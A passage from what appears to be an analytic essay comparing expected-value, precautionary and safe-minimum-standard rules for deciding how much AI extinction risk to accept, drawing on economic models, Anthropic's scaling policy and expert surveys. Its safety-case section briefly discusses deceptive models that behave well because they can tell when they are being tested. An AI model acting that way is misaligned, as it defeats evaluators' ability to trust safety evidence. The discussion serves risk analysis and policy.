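In Jones's second model, society takes the whole extinction risk at the moment it adopts AI. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below 1 − U<sub>0</sub>/U<sub>AI</sub>, where U<sub>0</sub> is welfare without AI and U<sub>AI</sub> is welfare with AI if humanity survives. Jones calculated this limit for growth of 10 percent a year and for an immediate jump to infinite consumption. He repeated both calculations assuming that AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to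 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If the curvature of the utility function is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does.

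Jones also found that giving the future more weight can justify taking a larger risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because many later generations would enjoy the longer lives. Here the expected-value rule departs furthest from the trusteeship that Bishop and Scott describe. A trustee who accepted a 90 percent chance of losing the whole estate would fail in the duty to keep the principal safe, however large the possible gain.

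The result depends on an assumption that Jones acknowledges many people would reject. His models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same danger either way. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse has reason to set lower risk limits than his.

The limits also compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and to apply such limits only then. A limit of 4.9 percent therefore does not justify accepting a 4 percent risk if a year of safety research could halve that risk. He also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which shows that delaying adoption of a technology with large benefits and harms can be optimal if the harms are partly irreversible.

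*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for transformative AI, which would outperform people at every economically valuable task. It compares AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year with ordinary growth of 1.75 percent. With log utility and a discount rate of 3 percent, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. The limit is much stricter, about one in 100,000, if the benefit of extra consumption diminishes faster (a utility curvature of 2, compared with 1 for log utility).

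That is thousands of times lower than Jones's limit for the same curvature, and the growth and discount rates explain little of the gap. The main cause is the value placed on life. Jones fits his utility function to the observed value of a year of life, which is six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life would have no value. With a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Using Jones's utility function in their comparison, while keeping their growth and discount rates, raises the limit to about 8 percent.

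The one-in-100,000 figure is therefore poor support for a near-total ban on transformative AI. But Growiec and Prettner report that some leaders of AI companies have suggested a risk of 10 to 25 percent, which is above even 8 percent. On expected value alone, a planner who believed those leaders and saw no prospect of large gains in life expectancy should refuse to go ahead.

### What a lower risk is worth

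Even if AI development goes ahead, a society can decide how much to pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, this could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income on safety every year until then. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

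The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent extinction risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

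An approximate condition explains the zeros. Some spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available and W is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the extinction risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be nothing. An advocate of the safe minimum standard would find this hard to accept, because a one in 1,000 chance of extinction is still a chance of an irreversible loss, and a small programme of safety research would be easy to afford.

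Growiec and Prettner find that the case for safety spending holds even under log utility, the assumption that most favours taking the gamble. They calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year forever to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in their model grows fast enough to return to its original level in about seven years. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80 percent, so this result depends less on the assumed value of life than their limit of one in 100,000 does.

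These models all make assumptions about economies that do not yet exist. Shulman and Thornley make fewer in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, because they apply the US government's standard cost-benefit methods to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. In their judgement, the measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. An American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, with a discount rate of 7 percent a year, those lives are worth $646 billion.

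About $517 billion of this benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass the test even if benefits to later generations are ignored. But only about $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, and the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement about the whole package. The calculation therefore supports the claim that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes in general more strongly than it supports paying for any particular AI safeguard.

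Shulman and Thornley prefer cost-benefit analysis to the argument that the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. They think that argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept those sacrifices. Cost-benefit analysis limits the sacrifice because it is based largely on what citizens would pay for their own safety. Bishop's exception for unacceptable costs also limits the sacrifice, but it does not calculate the limit.

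### From a risk estimate to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues explain how a risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. A regulator, or a company if no regulator does so, first chooses the risk threshold. Analysts then build risk models of the paths from an AI capability to harm. They use these models to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold.

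Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and analysts expect five groups to attempt one each year. The capability threshold would then be roughly the point at which a model without safeguards raises each group's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points.

The regulator weighs costs and benefits when choosing the risk threshold. Larger benefits and more expensive safeguards are both reasons to set a looser one. Few regulators have done this weighing systematically, but maritime regulators have tried. They estimated from aviation how much benefit, measured by company revenue, should accompany each death that society accepts, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues warn that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

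Uncertainty can be a reason for a stricter threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that is larger when the harm is more serious and less reversible. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would require. The Dutch nuclear limit is a probability of one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, but one in 10 million for an accident that kills 100. The second limit is a hundred times lower, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would make it ten times lower.

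A regulator who sets a separate limit for each danger may allow a high total risk. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. An AI developer with separate thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber risks would similarly need to check their sum.

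For now, Koessler and colleagues want these estimates to inform capability thresholds, not determine them. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it in place, either because the capability brings substantial benefits or because there are good reasons to doubt the estimate. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company that wants to release a model can easily misuse it. Koessler and colleagues also recognise that companies may produce artificially low estimates, so they suggest that regulators verify the figures or require outside assessors, with different people estimating each step on the path to harm.

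### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic's policy requires it to weigh risks against benefits. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, it must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and make a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, approve the report.

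If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high but defends going ahead partly by citing marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment and analyse the benefits of continuing. It must describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

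Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under this system. The company rated its risks as low or very low and concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The main benefit it cited was that continuing its work kept it in a position to do useful things, such as developing practical safety measures and informing the world about AI.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which models act on goals their developers did not intend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to a news story on Webull.

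Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, as an expected-value calculation does, but its policy does not require it to quantify either. The policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and specifies no method for comparing harms with benefits, so outsiders cannot tell how much further the risk would have to rise before the company reached a different conclusion.

A cost-benefit test is also easier to pass than the expected-value rule, which requires the best available option. In the example of the published weights, publishing immediately passes a cost-benefit test because the benefits exceed the costs by $5 billion, but waiting is worth $9 billion. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but not why releasing a model now is better than releasing it after several more months of safety work.

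## The precautionary case for requiring proof of safety first

An expected-value calculation needs an estimate of the risk, and people who want to go ahead can easily treat a missing estimate as a low one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators similarly disregarded the chance of harm from asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time researchers established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Advocates of the precautionary rule want society to act without waiting for such proof, but they disagree about how much the rule should demand.

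### Weak and strong precaution

The usual example of weak precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. They can still decline to act because the measures cost too much.

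About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote the best-known strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. It sets no limit on cost, but it requires people to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

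In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considers the weak form of the principle sensible but a truism, because no rational society waits for certainty before acting. Yet he cites a poll in which nearly one in five Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem, so the weak form does rule out an argument that some people use.

Other versions fall between these two forms. Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein quotes, describes a margin-of-safety version, which keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Another version requires the best available protective technology unless the proponent shows that the activity poses no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the activity until the proponent shows the same.

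Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A poorly understood AI model goes on sale if critics must prove that it is dangerous, but stays in the laboratory if the developer must prove that it is safe. Seidl and Tisdell point out that how much proof to require is a separate question. Nobody can prove absolutely that a technology is harmless, so requiring absolute proof would block every technology. A rule could instead require the standard of evidence that regulators expect for a new medicine.

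The best practical argument for placing the burden of proof on the proponent is that companies have a reason to pay for safety research if they can't sell a product without evidence that it is safe. Alessandra Arcuri, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, observes that a company may avoid looking for dangers if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. The argument is especially strong for AI, because outsiders can learn little about an unreleased model without the developer's help.

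Another argument is historical. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel compares cases in which regulators acted too late with cases that critics call excessive precaution. Delay often led to serious and lasting harm. In the supposed cases of excess, governments had often imposed no regulation, or only a mild and easily reversed measure, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel attributes the pattern to politics, because an influential party gains from the activity now while the harm is uncertain or distant. The comparison is good evidence that governments tend to act late on hazards such as toxic chemicals. But it may understate the harm caution can do, because it is hard to count the people a rejected technology would have saved.

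### Rules for catastrophes

Strong precaution against every possible harm would be very expensive, so several authors reserve it for catastrophes. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version that uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) quotes his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, one chooses B, which seems right if nobody knows the odds. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and B almost always led to the slap, A might be better.

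Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions, all but the last of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the decision-makers could not accept.
- The threats are realistic.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases cares a great deal about the gains that caution would forfeit, and Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A delay of a few months fits the condition much better than a permanent ban. But Steel reads Gardiner as also requiring certainty that the precaution will avoid the catastrophe, and a delay only postpones the catastrophe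 if nobody learns how to make the model safer in the meantime.

Steel and Sunstein both discuss the objection that Gardiner's rule is trivial, because society should obviously avoid a catastrophe if it can do so at almost no cost, and many other decision rules lead to the same conclusion. Steel adds that this easy case offers little guidance when caution is expensive. But Gardiner applies the rule less strictly than he words it. He argued that climate change meets the condition about gains because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was reportedly manageable for the world economy. If a manageable cost is enough, his rule is no longer trivial, and it comes close to Bishop's.

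Sunstein also makes an exception for catastrophes, despite criticizing strong precaution in general. *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) calls this exception the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When nobody can assign probabilities to catastrophic risks, regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of these. Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that one reason for such a principle is that politicians may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent the harm later, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value.

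His 2024 essay, which discusses AI directly, adds a rough cost test. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by eliminating it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology would bring a net gain of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would require a ban, which makes little sense if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. A ban would be far easier to defend if the worst case were millions of deaths.

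Sunstein also points out that a society facing many potential catastrophes could spend everything it has on eliminating one. He still concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### Whether precaution forbids itself

In 2003, Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution was that it "leads in no direction at all", because restrictions create risks too. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps other patients from getting good ones. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of fossil fuels, and substitutes for asbestos can also cause cancer. When the American government considered stricter limits on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would drive people to private wells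 with even more arsenic.

The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a model could help criminals break into hospital computers but could also help hospitals find the weaknesses first. If the rule forbids any choice that might cause serious harm, it forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they focus on one danger at a time, and because they mind losses from a new technology more than missing out on its benefits.

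Alan Randall, the economist who wanted to keep biodiversity out of routine trade-offs, replies that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the rule. Randall argues that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. His reply works when one danger is much graver than the other, such as when releasing a model might cause a pandemic and delaying it would postpone a better search engine. It does not resolve the hospital example, in which patients could die either way.

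Requiring a minimum of plausibility doesn't solve the problem either. Hopster writes that doom scenarios must meet such a minimum before they justify precautions, which keeps the rule from reacting to fantasies. But as Steel points out, the side effects of a precaution may meet it too. Steel also rejects the argument that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A regulation is an act of government, so the government causes any harm the regulation does.

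Steel builds consistency into the rule itself. Each version of his rule combines a type of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. A precaution is consistent if the version that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Regulators should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions, a requirement Steel calls efficiency. To construct a version, they choose a safety target, then look for the least demanding level of evidence that gives consistent advice.

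For example, suppose regulators want to prevent any AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, and they consider withholding a model whenever it could plausibly contribute to one. Withholding the model could just as plausibly slow vaccine research and lead to 1,000 deaths, so the same rule would recommend both withholding the model and not withholding it. The regulators could demand stronger evidence, such as a trial in which novices using the model completed dangerous laboratory steps. If the trial showed this and nobody had comparable evidence about the vaccines, the rule could consistently recommend withholding the model. The regulators could also change the precaution and give access only to approved vaccine laboratories. If both precautions met the target, efficiency would favour the cheaper one.

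Requiring more evidence makes the rule consistent and answers the objection that it leads to paralysis in most cases, but it also means ignoring some weaker warnings. When the evidence for catastrophe is equally strong for both options and no third option exists, the rule gives no way to choose between them.

### Applying precaution to AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) applies the precautionary case most directly to AI. It proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that their activities keep certain risks below limits the regulators have set. The developer would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear regulators already require reactor designers to show that damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

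Wasil and colleagues give illustrative limits of one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They do not state in their table whether these limits apply per year or per model. If each model were allowed a risk of one in 100,000 and companies released 100 models a year, the total risk could reach one in 1,000 every year.

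The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internal workings or training, and from the developer's security and emergency planning. In one proposed test, developers would have to pick out the deceptive models from a group of 100 that all behave identically, using only tools that examine the models' internal workings. The test matters because good behaviour is weak evidence if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Wasil and colleagues also treat a developer's failure to understand part of a system as a source of risk, so critics would not have to explain how a model might fail.

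Meeting the limits would be very hard. Even if researchers can safely provoke a fault, a developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, because (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>300,000</sup> ≈ 0.05. Nobody can test for a global catastrophe this way, so the developer would have to rely on understanding how the system works. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. If that remains true of a dangerous model, requiring proof at this standard amounts to banning the model until the science improves. Some advocates would welcome this, but they should defend the requirement as a ban.

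Someone must also judge whether a developer has met the burden of proof. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own case for releasing a model is good enough, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to prove safety to a regulator before release. Requiring affirmative safety would therefore be a considerable change from practice in 2026.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to governments instead of developers. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence as well as to the environment. They write that experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction but generally agree that it is above zero. On this argument, the principle and the right to life in human rights law would together oblige states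 to regulate AI without waiting for scientific certainty.

The argument depends on the precautionary principle's legal status, which lawyers have long disputed. Druzin and colleagues accept that its exact legal boundaries remain unsettled. Sunstein quotes a 1997 article that found opinion divided on whether it had become binding custom, and an American official who in 2002 compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Even if the argument succeeds, it mainly establishes a duty like the one in the Rio Declaration, under which governments could not cite uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. They might meet that duty with audits and published safety frameworks, without requiring any developer to prove that a model is safe.

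### Precaution and the safe minimum standard

The safe minimum standard also tells people to act before they know the odds, but it differs from both forms of precaution.

| | Weak precaution (Rio) | Strong precaution (Wingspread) | Safe minimum standard (Bishop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A possible irreversible loss |
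| Who bears the burden of proof | The declaration does not assign it | The proponent of the activity | The proponent, according to Seidl and Tisdell |
| Whether costs count | Yes, measures must be cost-effective | The statement sets no limit | Yes, if they become intolerable |
| What ends the restriction | New evidence, or measures that are no longer cost-effective | Evidence of safety | Evidence that the loss is no longer a danger, or an intolerable cost |

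The safe minimum standard has a narrower trigger than strong precaution. If an AI medical adviser might make thousands of people ill for a week, strong precaution would apply, but the standard would not, because the patients would recover. The standard also protects a condition, such as a healthy fish stock, from any combination of activities that threatens it, whereas a precautionary regulator may judge each activity separately.

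Seidl and Tisdell regard the reversed burden of proof as inherent in the standard. A developer could meet that burden by showing that a model poses no plausible threat of irreversible loss or, under Bishop's exception, that society would suffer intolerably without it. But Ciriacy-Wantrup also requires people who propose safeguards to show that their measures work at the lowest cost.

Steel's efficiency requirement favors the cheapest adequate safeguard but does not limit how much society has to pay for it. If that safeguard costs $500 billion, his rule still recommends it, provided the expense would not itself cause the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. The safe minimum standard also favors the cheapest safeguard, but it lets society refuse to pay if the sacrifice would be intolerable.

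The difference matters most when research fails to settle whether a model is safe. Suppose withholding the model costs society $2 billion a month and tests remain inconclusive for ten years. Under strong precaution, the restriction stays throughout. Under the standard, officials could lift it once they judged the cost, by then $240 billion, intolerable, even though the danger had not changed. This prevents an endless ban, but it also means officials can lift the restriction just when a danger has proved hardest to understand.

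Economists disagree about whether the safe minimum standard is a form of precaution. Willis wrote in 1997 that the standard follows the precautionary principle in assuming that the benefits of preservation are large, but is less strict about protecting biodiversity. On this view, it is roughly a precautionary rule with a stated cost limit. Seidl and Tisdell criticise Willis, arguing that both ideas reflect distrust of scientific forecasts and are meant to keep options open, but have different purposes. Precaution applies to many environmental problems, while the standard applies only to conservation and is one of several ways to keep options open.

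Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different versions. Willis's description fits Bishop's version much better than Ciriacy-Wantrup's, which had no cost limit. But a cost limit does not by itself set Bishop's rule apart from precaution, because some precautionary rules have one too. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which Sunstein largely approves of, call for officials to examine costs and benefits before taking precautionary measures. Under Bishop's rule, it is not enough for costs to exceed the measured benefits to justify an irreversible loss.

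## Are the probabilities of AI catastrophe good enough to calculate with?

The expected-value rule requires probabilities, while Ciriacy-Wantrup designed the safe minimum standard for decisions in which nobody has them. He followed the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from risk, where people know the odds, as in a coin toss. If planners know the odds of an AI catastrophe in the same way, they can calculate expected values and have little need of the standard. Otherwise, their result may be only a guess that looks like a measurement.

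A rough probability is good enough if the whole plausible range lies on one side of the probability at which a safeguard breaks even. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion that would otherwise occur with probability p. On expected value, the safeguard is worth buying if p × 100 > 10, so the break-even probability is 10 percent. If experts' estimates run from 15 to 60 percent, the safeguard is worth buying on every estimate, even though the experts disagree widely. If the estimates run from 5 to 20 percent, the disagreement is smaller, but the decision remains open because the range includes 10 percent.

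### Two games without probabilities

Ciriacy-Wantrup compared his standard to minimax loss, a strategy that minimises the largest possible loss without using probabilities. In 1991 Richard Ready and Bishop tested the comparison with two games. *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices* (Rogers and Sinden, 1993) sets out both games in symbols. Suppose protecting a wild species costs 10 and a cure derived from it would be worth 100.

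In the insurance game, the species would certainly cure a particular disease, but nobody knows whether the disease will appear. Protecting the species costs 10 either way. Without protection, society loses 100 if the disease appears. The minimax loss rule therefore favours protection, because it limits the maximum loss to 10 instead of 100.

In the lottery game, the disease will certainly appear, but nobody knows whether the species will cure it. The disease is part of the starting point, so a cure counts as a gain of 100. Protection brings either a net gain of 90 or a loss of 10, while development brings neither gain nor loss. Minimax loss now favours development, because its largest loss is 0, compared with 10 for protection.

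| Option | Loss if the species proves useless | Loss if it proves valuable | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance game: protect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Insurance game: develop | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Lottery game: protect | 10 | −90 (a gain) | 10 | 10 |
| Lottery game: develop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

In both games, protection leaves society 10 worse off if the species proves useless and 90 better off if it proves valuable. The games differ only in their starting point, yet minimax loss leads to opposite choices. This is a serious defect for AI decisions because companies can often choose their starting point. A company could describe a safeguard against cyberattacks as insurance against new losses. If criminals already had similar tools, it could instead treat the attacks as part of the starting point and describe the same safeguard as a lottery ticket.

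To fix this, the economist Dennis Palmini proposed in 1999 using minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. In both games, the worst regret from protecting a species is 10, the cost of protecting one that turns out to be useless. The worst regret from destroying a species is 90, because destroying a valuable one means losing 100 instead of 10 in one game and missing a net gain of 90 in the other. Minimax regret therefore favours protection in both games.

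Minimax regret favours development instead if protection is expensive enough. If protection costs 60, the regret is 60 for protecting a useless species and 100 − 60 = 40 for destroying a valuable one. In general, minimax regret favours protection when protection costs less than half the possible loss.

This resembles Bishop's exception for intolerable costs but sets a different limit. If a rich society could easily bear a cost of 60, Bishop's rule would still require protection. And if the possible loss is human extinction, half of that loss probably exceeds anything society could pay, so minimax regret would almost always require protection.

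Palmini's repair also implicitly reintroduces a probability. The expected-value rule favours protection when p is greater than the cost divided by the loss, and in these games minimax regret always leads to the same choice as that rule with p set at 50 percent. At a cost of 10, someone following minimax regret would protect against a danger even if its probability were one in a million. At a cost of 60, the same person would accept a danger with a probability of 90 percent, although the break-even probability is 60 percent.

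Openly assuming equal probabilities would be worse. Bishop and Scott show this with the example of a dam that might wipe out a fish species. If the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, each gets a probability of one half. But the fish could survive either because the water stays warm enough or because they find new spawning grounds. An analyst who lists these as separate outcomes gives extinction a probability of only one third. Minimax regret avoids this problem, since splitting an outcome in two doesn't change the largest regret.

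A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the choice between the others. Suppose withholding a model causes a loss of 60 whether or not it is dangerous, while releasing it causes no loss if it is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. The largest regret is 40 for release and 60 for withholding, so minimax regret favours release. Now add a defence programme with a net loss of 90 if the model is harmless and zero if it is dangerous. The largest regret from release rises to 100, while that from withholding stays at 60 and the programme's is 90. Minimax regret now favours withholding the model, even though it does not favour the programme that changed the result.

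Theorists have not found a rule for choosing without probabilities that everyone must accept. Bishop and Scott cite a 1972 paper in which Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms for rational choice under pure uncertainty. A person who follows the axioms considers only each option's best and worst outcomes. Minimax loss satisfies the axioms, but so does picking the option with the best possible outcome, so by this standard neither extreme caution nor extreme optimism is irrational.

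Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 work suggests a more promising rule for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. They would calculate each option's expected loss across the range, then choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. If the range were 5 to 20 percent, going without the $10 billion safeguard could mean an expected loss of $20 billion, so they would buy it. If the range were 1 to 5 percent, they would not. This rule keeps much of the standard's caution and still allows good evidence of a low risk to change the decision, but it requires an upper limit on the probability that people can trust.

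### When the worst outcomes dominate

Adding more outcomes to an expected-value calculation can make the answer less reliable. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman used the example of climate change to show that this can happen when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a probability of 10 percent, and each loss ten times larger is one fifth as likely. The losses then add $0.1 billion, $0.2 billion, $0.4 billion and so on to the expected loss, so the total depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. If each larger loss were instead one twentieth as likely, the amounts added would halve at every step and the total would never exceed $0.2 billion.

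Weitzman's main point was that fat tails arise from a lack of data. Let y be the growth of consumption between now and some future date, measured in logarithms, and let γ be the curvature of utility. The value today of one more unit of guaranteed future consumption is then proportional to the average of e<sup>−γy</sup>. If y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread σ, this average is

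e<sup>−γμ + γ²σ²/2</sup>

which is finite. But people who have to estimate σ from limited experience must allow for the possibility that it is much larger than it seems. When Weitzman averaged over these possibilities, the distribution of y had a fat tail and the value became infinite. Taken literally, this means that no present sacrifice is too large for a little more security in the worst case.

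Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally. He made it finite by limiting how bad a catastrophe could be, based on the value of human survival. But the result then depended heavily on that limit, and data are little help in setting it.

Other economists questioned how much follows from this. William Nordhaus replied that the infinity depends on assuming that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach destitution. People who valued consumption this way would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny risk of extinction, and real societies do not. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, fat tails need not justify more spending than thin ones. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit of security does not mean society should give up everything, because once people have secured some minimum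 for the worst case, further security has only finite value.

The replies to Weitzman's result remove the infinity, but the answer can still depend on assumptions about the worst outcomes. For example, Growiec and Prettner's limit on extinction risk is much stricter than Jones's limits, mainly because of a different assumption about the value of life. Weitzman's result is therefore a good reason to distrust a single expected-value figure for a catastrophe. It is a weaker argument for the safe minimum standard, because it does not establish how much anyone should sacrifice.

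### What AI researchers estimate

Even with an agreed value for human survival, an expected-value planner still needs the probability of losing it. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. It also reports a mean of 50.5 percent from an audience at Harvard University, who were asked a similar question before a talk on AI risk. People who attend such a talk are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.

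Using the mean instead of the median can change the result of a calculation. If nine experts give a probability of 1 percent and a tenth gives 90 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 9.9 percent. A planner who considers each expert equally likely to be right should use the mean, but a few extreme answers can decide the result. In Jones's models, an extinction risk of up to 7.1 percent is acceptable with γ = 2 and infinite consumption. The surveyed researchers' median is below that limit, but their mean is more than twice the limit.

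Extreme answers are fairly common. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Estimates from well-known figures vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 46 percent from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while other experts put the risk near zero. Many of these estimates do not specify a period, and some refer to extinction while others include a permanent loss of control.

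Nobody can check these forecasts against past AI catastrophes. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were the same every year, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only annual risks above 26 percent, and a century would rule out only those above 3 percent.

Even if the experts agreed, their estimates would not produce a threshold, because the surveys cover the risk from AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would change that risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 20 percent may think that withholding one model would barely reduce it, or would increase it by letting a more careless developer take the lead.

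The surveys are more useful to an advocate of the safe minimum standard, who needs to show only that irreversible loss is a serious possibility. They show that many people who know the technology well believe it is, but not whether those people have good reasons.

### Cyberattacks, where data exist

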